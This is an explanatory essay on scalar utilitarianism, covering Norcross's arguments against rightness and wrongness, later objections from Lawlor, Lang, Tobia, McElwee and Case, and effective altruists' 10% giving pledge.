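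Suppose Ruth saves one child during a plague that kills thousands. The resulting state of the world is terrible, but her act isn't. We could instead call an act bad if it leaves things worse than they would otherwise have been, but whether it does depends on which alternative we compare it with. Ruth's $600 gift leaves things better than if she had given nothing and worse than if she had given $6,000. The consequentialist can state both comparisons, but neither makes the gift simply good or bad.

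Howard-Snyder and Norcross then consider two further ideas about what wrongness is. One is that to do wrong is to be blameworthy, which they say consequentialists cannot accept because of their own views about blame. The other is that if an act is wrong, that is a reason not to do it, but they reply that an act's badness is just as good a reason. They conclude that consequentialists can make no sense of the concept of wrongness.

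Norcross developed the case in two 2006 papers, *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* and *Reasons without demands*. They share most of their text, including the argument's best-known example.

### Smith and Jones

Norcross starts by contrasting consequentialists with deontologists, who hold that the kind of act matters as well as its results. A deontologist may think an act wrong because it breaks a promise or kills an innocent person. These properties do not come in degrees, since Ruth either keeps her promise or breaks it. A consequentialist judges an act right or wrong by how much good it does compared with the alternatives, and that does come in degrees. Norcross asks why rightness should not come in degrees as well.

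This does not yet prove anything, since winning the long jump depends on distance but is still all or nothing. Norcross also needs to show that a consequentialist has no use for the yes-or-no property.

He asks us to suppose that the rich must give at least 10% of their income to the poor. Smith is torn between giving 9% and 10%, while Jones is torn between 11% and 12%. Each earns $500,000, so the extra 1% is $5,000. You have some time to persuade them to give the higher amount. If the 10% line matters, you should concentrate on Smith, since only he might do something wrong. But a utilitarian would divide the time equally, because $5,000 buys the same number of bednets whoever gives it.

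A defender of the line could say that it matters only a little, so Norcross adds a harder case. The threshold is now $10,000 for both men. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000.

| Case | Smith's extra gift | Jones's extra gift | Who would cross the line | Whom a utilitarian would rather persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | $5,000 | $5,000 | Smith | No preference |
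| Dollar amounts | $1,000 | $1,001 | Smith | Jones |

Let w be the importance of crossing the line, measured in dollars given to charity. Persuading Smith is worth 1,000 + w, and persuading Jones is worth 1,001, so anyone who sets w above $1 should prefer to persuade Smith. A utilitarian would prefer to persuade Jones even if his extra gift exceeded Smith's by only a cent, so for her w is zero. Norcross adds that if she could not influence either man, she would not hope more fervently that Smith gives his larger sum than that Jones gives his.

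The example is aimed at satisficers, because a maximizer thinks that 10% and 12% are both wrong if the two men could do more good by giving more. To adapt it for maximizers, we can simply have Smith waver between the best gift available to him and one that is $1,000 smaller, while Jones wavers between two poor gifts that are $1,001 apart. A maximizer should also want you to persuade Jones, even though only Smith can end up doing what she considers right.

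In *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism*, Kevin Tobia reconstructs the percentage version of the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. A utilitarian decides how to divide her time using considerations that are fundamental to utilitarianism.
2. Persuading either man would increase utility by the same amount.
3. Persuading Smith would lead him to do a right act instead of a wrong one, whereas Jones will do a right act in any case.
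4. The utilitarian divides her time equally.
5. So rightness and wrongness were not among her considerations.
6. So they are not fundamental to utilitarianism.

Tobia points out that step 2 holds only if the two men have the same income and are equally easy to persuade, and if nothing but the money affects anyone's well-being. In real life, Smith might be so pleased to reach a round 10% that he keeps giving at that level for decades. A utilitarian would then have good reason to talk to him first, but only because of the extra money.

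The argument also depends on inferring what is fundamental in a utilitarian's theory from what she considers when trying to persuade someone. Lawlor (2009) objects in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism* that the argument shows only that consequentialists do not care about permissibility.

### Why the best is not special

Norcross next objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If someone says that giving 10% is right and giving 9% is wrong, we can ask why the line isn't at 9% or 11%. Making the line fuzzy does not help, because we would still need to know why the fuzzy region is around 10% and not 30%.

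Maximizers seem to have an answer. They put the line at the best available act, and the ranking of acts already determines which act that is. In a race, too, we care far more about the difference between first and second place than between seventh and eighth, even if the first two runners finish a fraction of a second apart.

Norcross replies that we also attach great significance to finishing in the top three, and give medals only to those runners. We could just as easily honour all three equally. He thinks these lines are conventions, and that treating the best act as the only acceptable one is a convention too.

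This reply is only partly convincing. The maximizer's line is less arbitrary than a 10% line because, barring ties, there is only one best option. But Norcross can grant this and still ask why doing the best should matter so much more than doing slightly less. Suppose the best gift Ruth can make is $30,000 and she gives $29,940. At $5,500 per death prevented, the missing $60 would have prevented about a hundredth of a death. The maximizer says she has acted wrongly, and says the same of someone with her salary who gives nothing.

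In a note, Norcross rejects the possible reply from a maximizer that Ruth's act is less wrong just because it is closer to the best. Someone who misses a train by a minute has missed it just as much as someone who misses it by an hour. The maximizer could add degrees of wrongness to her theory, but these would only repeat what the ranking already contains.

### Bart, Lisa and the zero point

The line between good and bad does seem to be a natural one on the scale, and Norcross agrees that a utilitarian can draw it without arbitrariness. The utilitarian gives each being that matters morally a positive number if its conscious experience is better than no experience at all, and a negative number if it is worse. The state of affairs is good if the sum of these numbers is positive and bad if it is negative.

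But a line can be natural without being important. Norcross imagines two powerful, amoral gods, Bart and Lisa. Bart is deciding whether to create a world that is very slightly good (+1) or very slightly bad (−1). Lisa is deciding between worlds worth +1 and +1 billion. Each will flip a coin unless you persuade them otherwise in the next five minutes, and you can talk to only one.

If Bart flips his coin, the world he creates will be worth 0 on average, so persuading him to choose the better world gains 1. If Lisa flips hers, her world will be worth about 500 million on average, so persuading her gains about 500 million. You should obviously talk to Lisa, even though both of her possible worlds are good and Bart may create a bad one.

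The argument does not depend on the number being huge. If Lisa's better world were worth only +4, persuading her would gain 1.5 on average, which is still more than 1. If it were worth +3, the gains would be equal and a utilitarian would have no preference. To a utilitarian, preventing a slightly bad world matters only for the two units between −1 and +1.

People who think preventing suffering is more urgent than creating happiness may talk to Bart when the numbers are close. They disagree with Norcross about what makes outcomes better, but could accept his argument after adjusting the numbers to reflect their view.

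### Three attempts to define wrongness by blame

Mill's remark about punishment suggests a way to draw a line without picking a point on the scale of goodness. Perhaps an act is wrong when it is appropriate to punish or blame the person who did it. Blame can be mild or severe, so wrongness could come in degrees. Norcross considers three ways to understand "appropriate".

On the first definition, an act is wrong if and only if we ought to punish or blame the person for it. But "ought" needs as much explanation as "wrong". Saying that we ought to blame a thief means that it would be wrong not to, so the definition explains the wrongness of the theft by the wrongness of failing to blame the thief. Norcross thinks that replacing "we ought to" with "we may" runs into the same problem.

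The second definition avoids the circle by using only results. It says that an act is wrong if and only if punishing the person who did it would produce the most good. This fits Sidgwick's view that utilitarians deciding what to praise should consider mainly "not the usefulness of the quality, but the usefulness of the praise". A utilitarian will say the same about blame, because blaming someone is an act like any other and its value depends on its results.

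Norcross argues that this definition conflicts with two things that everyone believes about wrongness:

- If an act is wrong, the same act is wrong when someone else does it in exactly similar circumstances, with the same intention and the same results. But the results of punishment can differ. Suppose two people commit identical frauds, and a newspaper later happens to report only one of them. Punishing that person might deter other people, while punishing the other deters nobody. The definition then makes only one of the frauds wrong.
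- Someone who does the best she can, and does very well indeed, has done nothing wrong. Norcross imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she possibly could and whose acts have never led to anyone's suffering or early death. Making her a scapegoat might still do more good than leaving her alone. The definition would then imply that she had acted wrongly, which is absurd.

Under the third, looser definition, an act is wrong if and only if there is a presumption in favour of blaming the person who did it, which other considerations can outweigh. This seems to deal with the case of Agnes, since her innocence creates a presumption against punishing her, even if punishing her would be best overall.

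Norcross replies with a case in which punishing Agnes would produce very slightly more good than leaving her alone. If her innocence counted for anything, it would outweigh such a small gain. But a utilitarian thinks punishing her is better, so for the utilitarian her innocence counts for nothing. The argument has the same structure as the dollar version of Smith and Jones, with innocence in place of the $10,000 line.

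Norcross concludes that utilitarians cannot accept any conceptual connection between wrongness and blameworthiness. This is too strong, because his three definitions do not cover fitting blame, which McElwee uses to explain duty. A utilitarian who accepts that notion can say that Agnes does not deserve blame even though punishing her would be best. Norcross does show that utilitarians cannot derive the notion of deserved blame from the value of results. They have to add it to their theory, and those who think that only results matter may not want to.

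He also rejects a simpler definition, on which "right" just means "supported by the strongest moral reasons". The best act always has the strongest reasons, so this would make maximization true by definition. But people who believe in supererogation think that there is more moral reason to go and help in the epidemic than to stay at home, and that staying at home is still permissible. Even if they are mistaken, they understand what the words mean. Maximizers can accept this and still claim that the best act is always required, as long as they defend it as a discovery about morality and not as a definition.

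### What happens to demands and heroism

In *Reasons without demands*, Norcross answers the complaints that maximizing utilitarianism requires too much sacrifice, leaves people too little moral freedom, and leaves no room for supererogatory acts.

Norcross agrees with the critics that we are not required to make large sacrifices, but only because he thinks we are not required to do anything. Making them may still be much better. If the doctor stays at home during the epidemic, he breaks no requirement, but Norcross does not say that he is morally unstained.

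In his view, Ruth is morally free in the sense that no act is demanded of her. But her options are not all equally worth choosing, so she cannot say that it makes no moral difference whether she gives $600 or $30,000.

He denies that there are supererogatory acts, strictly speaking, because without duties nothing can go beyond duty. But he thinks he can explain why people believe in them. We call acts heroic or saintly when they are considerably better than what we would expect of a reasonably decent person in the circumstances. We admire Ruth's gift of half her salary because it is far better than what we expect of decent people with $60,000 a year.

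The explanation depends on what "expect" means. If it means "predict", then in a town where nobody helps strangers, giving someone directions would count as heroic. If it means "require", the explanation brings back the requirements that Norcross removed. He can reply that no deep moral fact depends on the answer. "Reasonably decent" is a standard that people use to describe and encourage one another, and it may vary from place to place.

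Sidgwick had already defended using such a standard. In *The Methods of Ethics* he says it is natural to compare people with an average standard, not with our highest ideal, and to admire whatever rises above it. He thinks it useful to encourage this admiration, because people seem to need both praise and blame to do as well as they can.

*Reasons without demands* also proposes keeping the word "right" in a different role. We could call the best act ideally right, and other acts more or less right depending on how close they come to it. Norcross compares this with the way many Christians treat Christ as an example, trying to come closer to him without believing that they act wrongly whenever they fall short. He adds that the utilitarian ideal has the advantage that people can always meet it, because it is the best act available to them. Someone at a wedding where the wine has run out cannot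 turn water into wine, but he can drive to a shop and buy more. Norcross then suggests that the ideal might more plausibly involve sending the money to famine relief.

The demandingness objection does not apply to ideals, but Wolf's complaint about moral saints is about an ideal, not a duty. If the ideal for Ruth is to give away nearly everything and stop rehearsing with her choir, Wolf can still say it is not an attractive model for a human life.

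### How a theory without duties can guide people

Norcross expects readers to object that he has thrown the baby out with the bathwater. Morality is supposed to tell us what to do, and a theory without duties seems unable to. He states the objection in three premises:

1. An adequate moral theory has to guide action.
2. No theory guides action without telling people what they ought to do.
3. Scalar utilitarianism never tells people what they ought to do.

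He says that if "guide" means "tell us what we ought to do", premise 1 assumes that he is wrong. So he takes "guide" to mean "provide us with reasons for acting", accepts premise 1 on that reading, and rejects premise 2.

His main support for this is that other reasons guide us by degrees. If you believe that cauliflower is better for you than pizza, that belief affects what you eat, and the greater you think the difference is, the stronger the effect. This is true even if you don't think you are obliged to eat cauliflower. In the same way, Ruth can be guided by learning that giving $6,000 instead of $600 would prevent about one more death, and that giving $30,000 instead of $6,000 would prevent about four more.

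Believing that an act is wrong may, however, motivate people in a special way. Sidgwick thought that judging that one ought to do something brings a motive to do it, and Norcross adds that when other motives win, the person still feels guilt or uneasiness. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, but Norcross argues that his view does not depend on the answer. If they do, believing that an act will have bad results should also motivate us. If they do not, believing that an act is wrong motivates only people who want to avoid wrongdoing, and believing that an act will have better results can likewise motivate people who want to do good. He admits that few people care about doing the best they can, but adds that many do not care about doing what they ought to do either.

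The comparison with food also shows how little guidance Ruth gets. Health gives her a reason to eat cauliflower, but it doesn't settle how much she should care about health compared with pleasure. Norcross says that a moral theory cannot settle how much weight people give to moral reasons compared with reasons of self-interest or beauty. So even if Ruth knows exactly how many deaths each gift would prevent, she cannot learn from morality whether to give up her holiday. A friend with the same salary and the same moral beliefs could give five times as much, and neither of them would have misunderstood anything about morality. This will disappoint anyone who wants moral theory to set a standard for how much to give, though Norcross would say that no such standard exists.

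He does offer an explanation of why we expect one. Philosophers tend to use examples in which the options are far apart in value, such as helping an old lady across the road or mugging her, so it is easy to call one act right and the other wrong. Out of habit, we then assume that one option must be wrong even when the choice is between helping her and giving blood. People also think of morality as a set of commands, partly because commands are simple to apply. But commands can conflict, and then we have to add exceptions ("do not kill, unless ...") or accept that people sometimes cannot avoid doing wrong. Either way, much of the simplicity is lost.

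Even so, a society might be happier if its members believed in a clear line between right and wrong. Norcross thinks only extensive empirical research could settle this. Different lines would have different results, so we can rank them as we rank acts. Suppose 100 people with Ruth's salary hear that everyone must give 10%, and 30 of them do, raising $180,000. If they hear instead that everyone must give 50%, and only two do, they raise $60,000. The 10% rule is the better one to teach, even though nothing changes morally at 10%. If someone asks whether we ought to adopt the rule, Norcross can only answer that adopting it would be better.

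Shelly Kagan and Daniel Howard-Snyder raised a further objection with Norcross: if a consequentialist says nothing about right and wrong, what distinguishes her from anyone else with views about which outcomes are good? He answers that she believes an act's value compared with its alternatives depends entirely on its results, and that we have stronger moral reasons to do better acts. A deontologist can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still think that we have stronger moral reason to let five people die than to kill one.

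The other objection is that we normally test moral theories by checking their verdicts about right and wrong in particular cases, so a theory that gives no such verdicts cannot be tested. Norcross replies that this begs the question. A critic can also test how a scalar theory ranks actions. If it implied that giving nothing is better than giving $600, that would be a reason to reject it.

### Whom the argument is for

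Norcross writes for people who already find consequentialism attractive and does not defend it against its rivals. He also sets aside theories that give special weight to the agent's own interests and theories that rank outcomes only roughly. Rough rankings would change the problem. If there were only three grades of outcome, many of Ruth's possible gifts would tie for best, and even a maximizer would let her choose among them.

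Norcross does not think that removing the line helps with every objection to consequentialism. Critics also complain that consequentialists permit harming one person to benefit others. Ruth could kill her rich uncle and spend the inheritance on bednets. If the money prevented enough deaths and there were no bad side effects, a scalar consequentialist would have to rank the killing above leaving him alone, though it would not be required. Norcross's reply, which maximizers can also use, is that the complaint depends on the claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which consequentialists reject anyway. He adds that people who object to trading lives for small benefits accept bridges built for convenience, even when they know that several workers will die during construction.

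Most of a deontologist's duties are also safe from the Smith and Jones argument. She sees an important difference between keeping a promise and breaking it, however similar the results. But Norcross notes that the duty to help others (beneficence), which Kant and the deontologist W. D. Ross both accepted, is an exception. How much a person helps is a matter of degree, so a deontologist who says that the rich must give at least 10% can also be asked what is so different about 9%.

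She has answers that a utilitarian lacks. She might follow Murphy and say that 10% is each person's fair share, so giving less leaves part of a debt unpaid. Tobia observes that the line can also matter to rule consequentialists, and to contractualists, who derive moral rules from what people could agree to, if 10% is the minimum that a shared social code requires. But these answers support 10% only if there is independent reason to think that the fair share, or the minimum in the best code, is 10% rather than 5% or 20%.

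## 2009 to 2016: the first objections

The first detailed critics of the scalar view did not object to moral degrees themselves. In *Shades of Goodness* (2009), Lawlor argues that most moral theories have a gradable structure and that this improves them. In an article from the same year, he argues against Norcross's move from degrees of goodness to abolishing right and wrong.

### Properties that do not come in degrees

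Norcross had asked why rightness should be all or nothing if it depends on goodness, which comes in degrees. Lawlor replies with the example of the long jump, which shows that there is nothing odd about an all-or-nothing property depending on a gradable one. Norcross cannot avoid Lawlor's other example, being the best of the available acts, which depends on goodness but does not come in degrees. Scalar consequentialists believe that some acts are best, so they already accept an all-or-nothing property of this kind.

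Norcross's best answer is to give up this argument and make a narrower complaint. As McElwee suggests, the complaint might be that a consequentialist can notice that an act is best but has no reason to give it a special status out of proportion to how much better it is than the others.

Lawlor also denies that every threshold is arbitrary. Norcross himself, in the epidemic case, compares the risk to the doctor with the good he could do for the villagers. McElwee argues that features such as difficulty, risk and sacrifice can support a principled line, and that the line may be vague. He says that a fairly affluent person who gives away half her income clearly acts permissibly and one who gives a pittance clearly does not, but that we shouldn't expect a sharp boundary in between, any more than we expect one between having hair and being bald.

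This seems right, and it answers the complaint that the 10% figure is arbitrary. But a consequentialist may still have no reason to care about a vague threshold, even one set in a sensible place. The argument therefore depends on Norcross's example of Smith and Jones, two donors whom a utilitarian has limited time to persuade.

### What can Smith and Jones show?

Lawlor argues that the utilitarian's indifference between the two men shows only what she prefers other people to do, not whether Smith acts wrongly if he stops at 9%.

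Similarly, a road safety campaigner who wants only to reduce crashes would have no preference between slowing one driver from 71 to 69 miles an hour and slowing another from 75 to 73, if each prevented the same number of crashes. She would be indifferent even though only the first driver would come under the limit of 70. Her indifference is not evidence that there is no speed limit.

The speed limit exists, however, because a legislature passed it. A consequentialist's moral line has no such independent source, since she presumably believes in it because of her consequentialism. If nothing she cares about as a consequentialist depends on the line, it is hard to see why she should keep believing in it. Lawlor partly agrees, but the most he will say for the scalar view is that it is "the most honest form of consequentialism", because its defenders do not pretend to care about permissibility.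 That is nearly everything Norcross wanted to establish for his intended readers, who are already attracted to consequentialism, but it gives anyone who is sure that some acts are impermissible a reason to be suspicious of consequentialism.

A maximizer can better reply that rightness was never one of her goals. Her duty is to produce as much good as she can, and in the version of the case with dollar amounts she does that by persuading Jones, whose extra gift is a dollar larger. Counting other people's right acts would distract her from this duty, so her theory implies that she should ignore whether Smith ends up acting rightly. Norcross can only ask what "duty" adds, in her own decision, to the knowledge that persuading Jones does more good. Norcross (2025), replying to later critics in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, still maintains that neither maximizers nor satisficers can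 explain why rightness should matter morally.

Lang (2013), in *Should Utilitarianism Be Scalar?*, objects that the argument, which he calls the Persuasion Argument, fails, and that it would prove too much if it succeeded. McElwee gives a simple version of Lang's counterexample. Smith and Jones each earn $500,000. Smith is now wavering between giving 9% and 10% of his income, and Jones between 10% and 11%. You can persuade only one of them to give the higher amount, and the other will give his lower amount.

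| You persuade | Smith gives | Jones gives | Total | Whose gift is better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | Equally good |
| Jones | $45,000 | $55,000 | $100,000 | Jones's |

A utilitarian is indifferent between the two rows, so she does not care whether the men's gifts are equally good or one is better than the other. Norcross inferred from her indifference to the 10% line that right and wrong are unimportant. By the same reasoning, "better than" and "just as good as" are unimportant too. But according to the scalar view, morality consists entirely of such comparisons.

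No defender of the scalar view needs to accept this.

She is indifferent here for a different reason. Persuading either Smith or Jones would add $5,000 to his gift, so the two options balance. In *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism*, a reply to Lang, Kevin Tobia argues more generally that a fact can matter to a utilitarian without settling the decision in front of her. She surely cares that it would be better if everyone in Washington gave 20% instead of 10%, for example, but that does not help her choose between Smith and Jones.

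We can test whether something matters to her by changing it and holding everything else fixed. If Jones is wavering between 10% and 12%, his extra gift is worth $10,000, and she will go to him. So she responds to how much better one gift is than another. But if the sums stay the same and the line between right and wrong moves to 9%, 11% or 40%, she remains indifferent.

Lang could answer that the utilitarian responds only to the total amount of money, and so ignores comparisons between acts as well as rightness. But on the scalar view one act is better than another exactly to the extent that its results are better, so in caring about the money she cares about what makes the acts better. The view also compares only the options open to one person, so it gives no importance to whether Jones's gift is better than Smith's. The defender of the scalar view can therefore escape Lang's objection,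 but only by giving up the crude principle that whatever a utilitarian ignores in one decision is unimportant to her.

### Does a ranking tell anyone what to do?

Lawlor also objects that a bare ranking of actions gives too little guidance. He accepts that a scalar theory can guide action to some extent, but denies Norcross's claim that morality would lose little of its power to guide us if we abolished "ought".

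His test case is the Magic Game, which he takes from Tim Mulgan. Achilles is in a room with one locked door, a screen and a keypad. The screen shows n, the number of people living below the poverty line. Whatever number Achilles types, that many people will rise above the line, with no loss to him, and the door will open. Every number takes the same negligible effort. According to Tobia, Lawlor concludes that a maximizer can say Achilles has a conclusive reason to type n, whereas Norcross can say only that typing n is the best option.

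The objection rests on an idea that Lawlor credits to Andrew Williams. Norcross can usually point out that moral reasons compete with others, such as the agent's own comfort. But Achilles has no competing reasons, and in such a case Norcross could not plausibly deny that we ought to choose the act best supported by moral reasons.

But he can agree if "ought" means "has most reason to". McElwee, a critic of the scalar view, points out that this is one of the main senses of the word and thinks it is enough to meet the objection. He compares the scalar consequentialist to a consumer magazine that ranks every hi-fi. A magazine that named only the best one would be of little use to readers who could not afford it or had decided not to buy it. Similarly, a maximizer who tells Ruth that only the $30,000 gift is right can tell her nothing more in terms of right and wrong once she has decided against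 it. The scalar consequentialist can tell her that $6,000 is the next best and far better than $600.

McElwee thinks moral obligations have a "must" that recommendations lack: a magazine can recommend a hi-fi, but it can't tell anyone that they must buy it. He explains this "must" in terms of blame, so he treats its absence from the scalar view as a separate objection from the one about guidance. The scalar view seems to answer the guidance objection well.

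Lang suspects that the scalar view does well only by bringing duties back. If the goodness of results gives people reasons to act, he argues, utilitarians cannot easily avoid duties and requirements. Tobia accepts something like this and tries to use it to support the scalar view. Suppose that acts x, y and z would produce 3, 2 and 1 units of well-being. Tobia says there is a reason not to do y when x is an option, and a reason not to do z when x or y is. Each reason yields a demand, and anyone who meets them all does x. In the Magic Game, this means that Achilles types n. Tobia rejects the idea that each act comes with a reason in proportion to its value, because then there would be some reason simply to do z, even with x and y available.

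Applied to Ruth's four options, this yields three demands:

- Do not give nothing when you could give 1%, 10% or 50%.
- Do not give 1% when you could give 10% or 50%.
- Do not give 10% when you could give 50%.

Tobia counts it as an advantage that a person who does the second-best thing has met some of morality's demands and failed others, and so deserves both praise and blame. But the demands as he states them do not distinguish second-best acts from worse ones. If Ruth gives 10%, she breaks the last demand and keeps the other two. If she gives nothing, she breaks the first and keeps the other two, since she has not given 1% or 10%. To tell these choices apart, Tobia would have to weight each demand by how far the act falls short of the better ones, and he would then be relying on the ranking again.

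He also grants that full compliance with his proposal would be highly taxing, since Ruth can meet every demand only by giving $30,000. He does not find it obvious that complying with morality should be easy. That may be so, but maximizers can answer the demandingness objection in the same way, whereas Norcross had offered a theory to which the objection did not apply.

### Two senses of "demanding"

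Case (2016) argues that the objection still applies to Norcross's theory. People troubled by Singer's conclusion might think that morality does not require such sacrifices, or that we do not have most reason, all things considered, to make them. The first thought fits what Case calls the requirements view, on which a theory's demandingness depends on how burdensome its requirements are. The second fits his own account, the reasons view, on which it depends on the burdens the theory gives us most reason to bear.

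Case calls an act burdensome if it requires a significant sacrifice from the person who does it, is unpleasant to do, or conflicts with projects central to her life. Many philosophers hold that moral reasons are overriding, meaning that we always have most reason to do what morality requires. If they are right, a theory that requires burdensome acts is demanding in both senses. But a theory without requirements may still be demanding in the sense that concerns reasons.

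Case argues for the reasons view with the example of an onerous law that nobody enforces. Everyone agrees that the law is useless, but repealing it isn't worth the effort. On the requirements view, this law is demanding. Case grants that it is demanding in one sense, but doubts that this is the sense that worries critics of utilitarianism. It would be strange to worry about what morality requires without asking whether its requirements have any more authority than this law.

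The example shows that requirements without good reasons behind them are not much of a worry. It doesn't show that reasons without requirements are just as worrying as reasons with them, and Case doesn't claim that it settles the matter. He adds that the requirements view implies the scalar view could never be demanding, even if it gave people stronger reasons to sacrifice themselves than the maximizing view does. He finds this implausible, but a defender of Norcross might not, since it is what Norcross says.

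### From murder to famine relief

Case's main argument starts from Norcross's reply to people who think the scalar view asks too little. They say that morality does not merely advise us against murder. Norcross answers that the badness of a result gives us as much reason to avoid producing it as its wrongness would. We can replace "Do not murder, because it is wrong" with "Do not murder, because it is very bad", and lose nothing that matters. Case takes him at his word, and reasons as follows:

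1. The scalar view gives us as much reason to avoid murder for profit as the maximizing view does.
2. The maximizing view gives us a decisive reason to avoid murder for profit.
3. So the scalar view gives us a decisive reason to avoid murder for profit.
4. The scalar view gives us the same reason to donate all our disposable income to famine relief as it gives us to avoid murder for profit.
5. So the scalar view gives us a decisive reason to donate all our disposable income to famine relief.

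Norcross needs step 3 to answer people who think his theory is too weak. If the reasons view is correct, step 5 makes the theory as demanding as its maximizing rival.

Premise 4 is the doubtful one, and we can test it with Ruth's figures from the discussion of Singer. A death counts as 1,000 units, and Ruth would gain 110 by killing her rich uncle. Each gift prevents one death. She would lose 4 units by making the second gift, 64 by making the sixth and 128 by making the seventh. The example assumes that she would get away with the murder and that it has no other effects.

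Ruth's sixth gift would prevent as much harm as the murder would cause, and she would lose less by making it than by forgoing the murder. If 1,000 units of harm to her uncle outweigh her interest in gaining 110, then 1,000 units of harm to a child must outweigh her interest in keeping 64. This holds however heavily she weights her own interests, as long as she weights them the same way both times. Anyone who holds that only results matter, and that Ruth has a decisive reason not to kill, must therefore hold that she has a decisive reason to make at least six gifts, or $33,000 out of $60,000. The argument fails for the seventh gift, because she would lose more by making it than she would gain from the murder. Premise 4 is therefore a little too strong as Case states it, but the weaker version that survives is still quite demanding.

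A consequentialist might reply that real murders also cause grief and fear, so the reason against them is stronger than 1,000 units. But to excuse Ruth from every gift after the first, her own losses would have to count about 250 times as much as other people's. At that weight her gain of 110 counts as 27,500, and she would have most reason not to commit the murder only if it did more harm than 27 deaths.

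The table compares the three forms of consequentialism on both of Case's accounts. It supposes that a satisficer thinks one gift is enough.

| View | Gifts required | Gifts Ruth has most reason to make, if her losses count like anyone's | Gifts Ruth has most reason to make, if her losses count nine times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Satisficing | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Scalar | None | 9 | 6 |

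The views differ only in the column of requirements. Case draws the same conclusion about satisficing. Suppose two birthday presents cost the same and buying either is more than duty requires, but one would give 25 more units of pleasure. The satisficer and the scalar consequentialist agree that this present is better, and by how much. They disagree only about options below the threshold, which the satisficer calls wrong and the scalar consequentialist calls very bad. If Norcross is right that these words have the same force, the disagreement does not affect what anyone has most reason to do.

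### Two ways out

Norcross can reject premise 2. He leaves open how much moral reasons weigh against other reasons, so neither the maximizing view nor the scalar view by itself implies that anyone has a decisive reason to do anything. Ruth may then have most moral reason to make nine gifts but most reason, all things considered, to make two and keep her choir.

Case responds that a maximizer can say this too. The maximizer can hold that Ruth acts wrongly if she stops at two gifts, and add that people sometimes have good enough reason to act wrongly. If that relieves the burden for the scalar view, it does so equally for the maximizing view, and Norcross has gained nothing by giving up requirements.

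It also weakens his answer to those who think he asks too little. A weight that excuses Ruth from the sixth gift must be about 16 or more, and any weight above about 9 gives her most reason to kill her uncle. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die can excuse her from the gift without concluding that she has most reason to kill, but a consequentialist can't. Norcross can still say that the murder is far worse than leaving the uncle alone. But because he leaves the weights open, he can't say that his theory gives her a decisive reason not to do it.

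The other way out concerns blame. Guilt and resentment seem to fit wrong acts, not acts that are merely less good than they could have been. So the maximizing view implies that Ruth deserves blame for stopping at two gifts, and Norcross's scalar view does not. One might say that being open to blame is itself a burden, and that the scalar view removes it.

Case replies that the maximizing view has this implication only if we also assume that blame can be fitting and that whether it is fitting affects how demanding a theory is. A maximizer can deny that blame is ever fitting. J. J. C. Smart, the best-known defender of utilitarianism in the 1970s, wanted to replace talk of responsibility with the question "Whom would it be useful to blame?"

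Case then imagines two theories, A and B. On both, Sam has most reason to do a certain thing, and his reasons for doing it have the same total strength. According to A, Sam deserves blame if he doesn't do it, while according to B, nobody ever deserves blame. If A looks more demanding because blame is unpleasant and Sam wants to avoid it, then A gives him an extra reason to act. The two theories then no longer agree on the strength of his reasons, unless B contains some other reason that makes up the difference. Case concludes that the harder we think about such a pair, the less clear it is that one is more demanding than the other.

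The case in which B makes up the difference counts against his view. Suppose that one town fines residents $20 if they fail to clear the snow from their pavements, and another pays them $20 if they clear it. Residents of both towns have the same financial reason to clear the snow, but someone who doesn't is $20 poorer in the town with fines and no poorer in the other. It is natural to say that the town with fines demands more. If blame works like a fine, A can demand more of Sam than B does, even though Sam's reasons are equally strong under both.

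So blame gives the scalar view one considerable advantage, but only over maximizers who believe in fitting blame. They seem to be committed to blaming Ruth, who gives away $11,000 of her $60,000 a year. This advantage doesn't address the objection to the claim that Ruth has most reason to give away the next $5,500 as well.

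## From 2009: how effective altruists have answered the charge

On Case's argument, Ruth has strong reasons to give a large sum but no agreed point at which to stop. People who wanted to act on Singer's argument still needed to decide how much to give. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which Singer joined in its first month. Its members publicly promise to give at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective.

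### The 10% pledge

The promise lasts until the member retires. According to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, members may support any charity they sincerely believe is among the most effective at improving the world. At first the pledge covered only poverty in developing countries, but since about the start of 2015 members have been able to choose any cause. People who hesitate can take a Trial Pledge of 1% or more for between six months and five years. People who want to go further can pledge everything above a living allowance they set themselves, as 22 members have done. Giving What We Can explains elsewhere that the pledge is not legally binding.

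Ruth would owe $6,000 a year. Over a forty-year career she would give $240,000, enough to prevent about 44 deaths at $5,500 each. Under Singer's strong principle, she would have to give enough to prevent 360.

The organisation had about 700 members in 2014 and more than 3,500 by 2019. It announced its ten-thousandth member in *August News* (2025). Its latest count, in *A powerful community of effective givers*, is 11,588 lifetime members in 122 countries, plus 1,853 people on trial pledges. Together the two pledges have brought in $404 million.

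In *Why is the 10% Pledge 10%?*, Giving What We Can says that 10% is large enough to matter, is within reach of most people in rich countries, and recalls the tithes of Judaism and Christianity. It adds that 10% is only a minimum. These reasons do not show that morality requires giving 10%, and they do not depend on such a requirement.

The pledge does change how often Ruth has to face the question. Under Singer's principles, she faces it with every spare dollar. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer describes how Julia Wise, an early effective altruist, used to ask herself in the supermarket whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman elsewhere needed a vaccine for her child. She and her husband stopped this by deciding what they would give away over the next six months and treating the rest as theirs to spend. After Ruth makes her yearly gift, her next $5,500 would still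 prevent a death, but she no longer has to decide about it each time she shops.

### A standard chosen for its effects

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander went further and argued that people should treat giving 10% of their income as enough. He wrote *Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable* (2014) partly for readers who felt guilty whatever they did. He argued that if we tell people they are bad unless they give everything, they will feel guilty and give nothing, but many will give 10% if we tell them that this fulfils their duty. The figure is a Schelling point, an option people converge on because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. It is a round number, religions have long used it, and the members of Giving What We Can had already settled on it.

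He also offered a weaker argument. If everyone in the world gave 10%, charities would receive about $7 trillion a year, and he cited an estimate that ending global poverty would take about $100 billion a year. He concluded that someone who gives 10% has done her part and isn't at fault if others don't do theirs. This resembles Murphy's principle of fair shares, and the pond case raises the same problem for it. The argument also proves too much, because on these figures everyone could do their part by giving about a seventh of one per cent, which for Ruth is $86.

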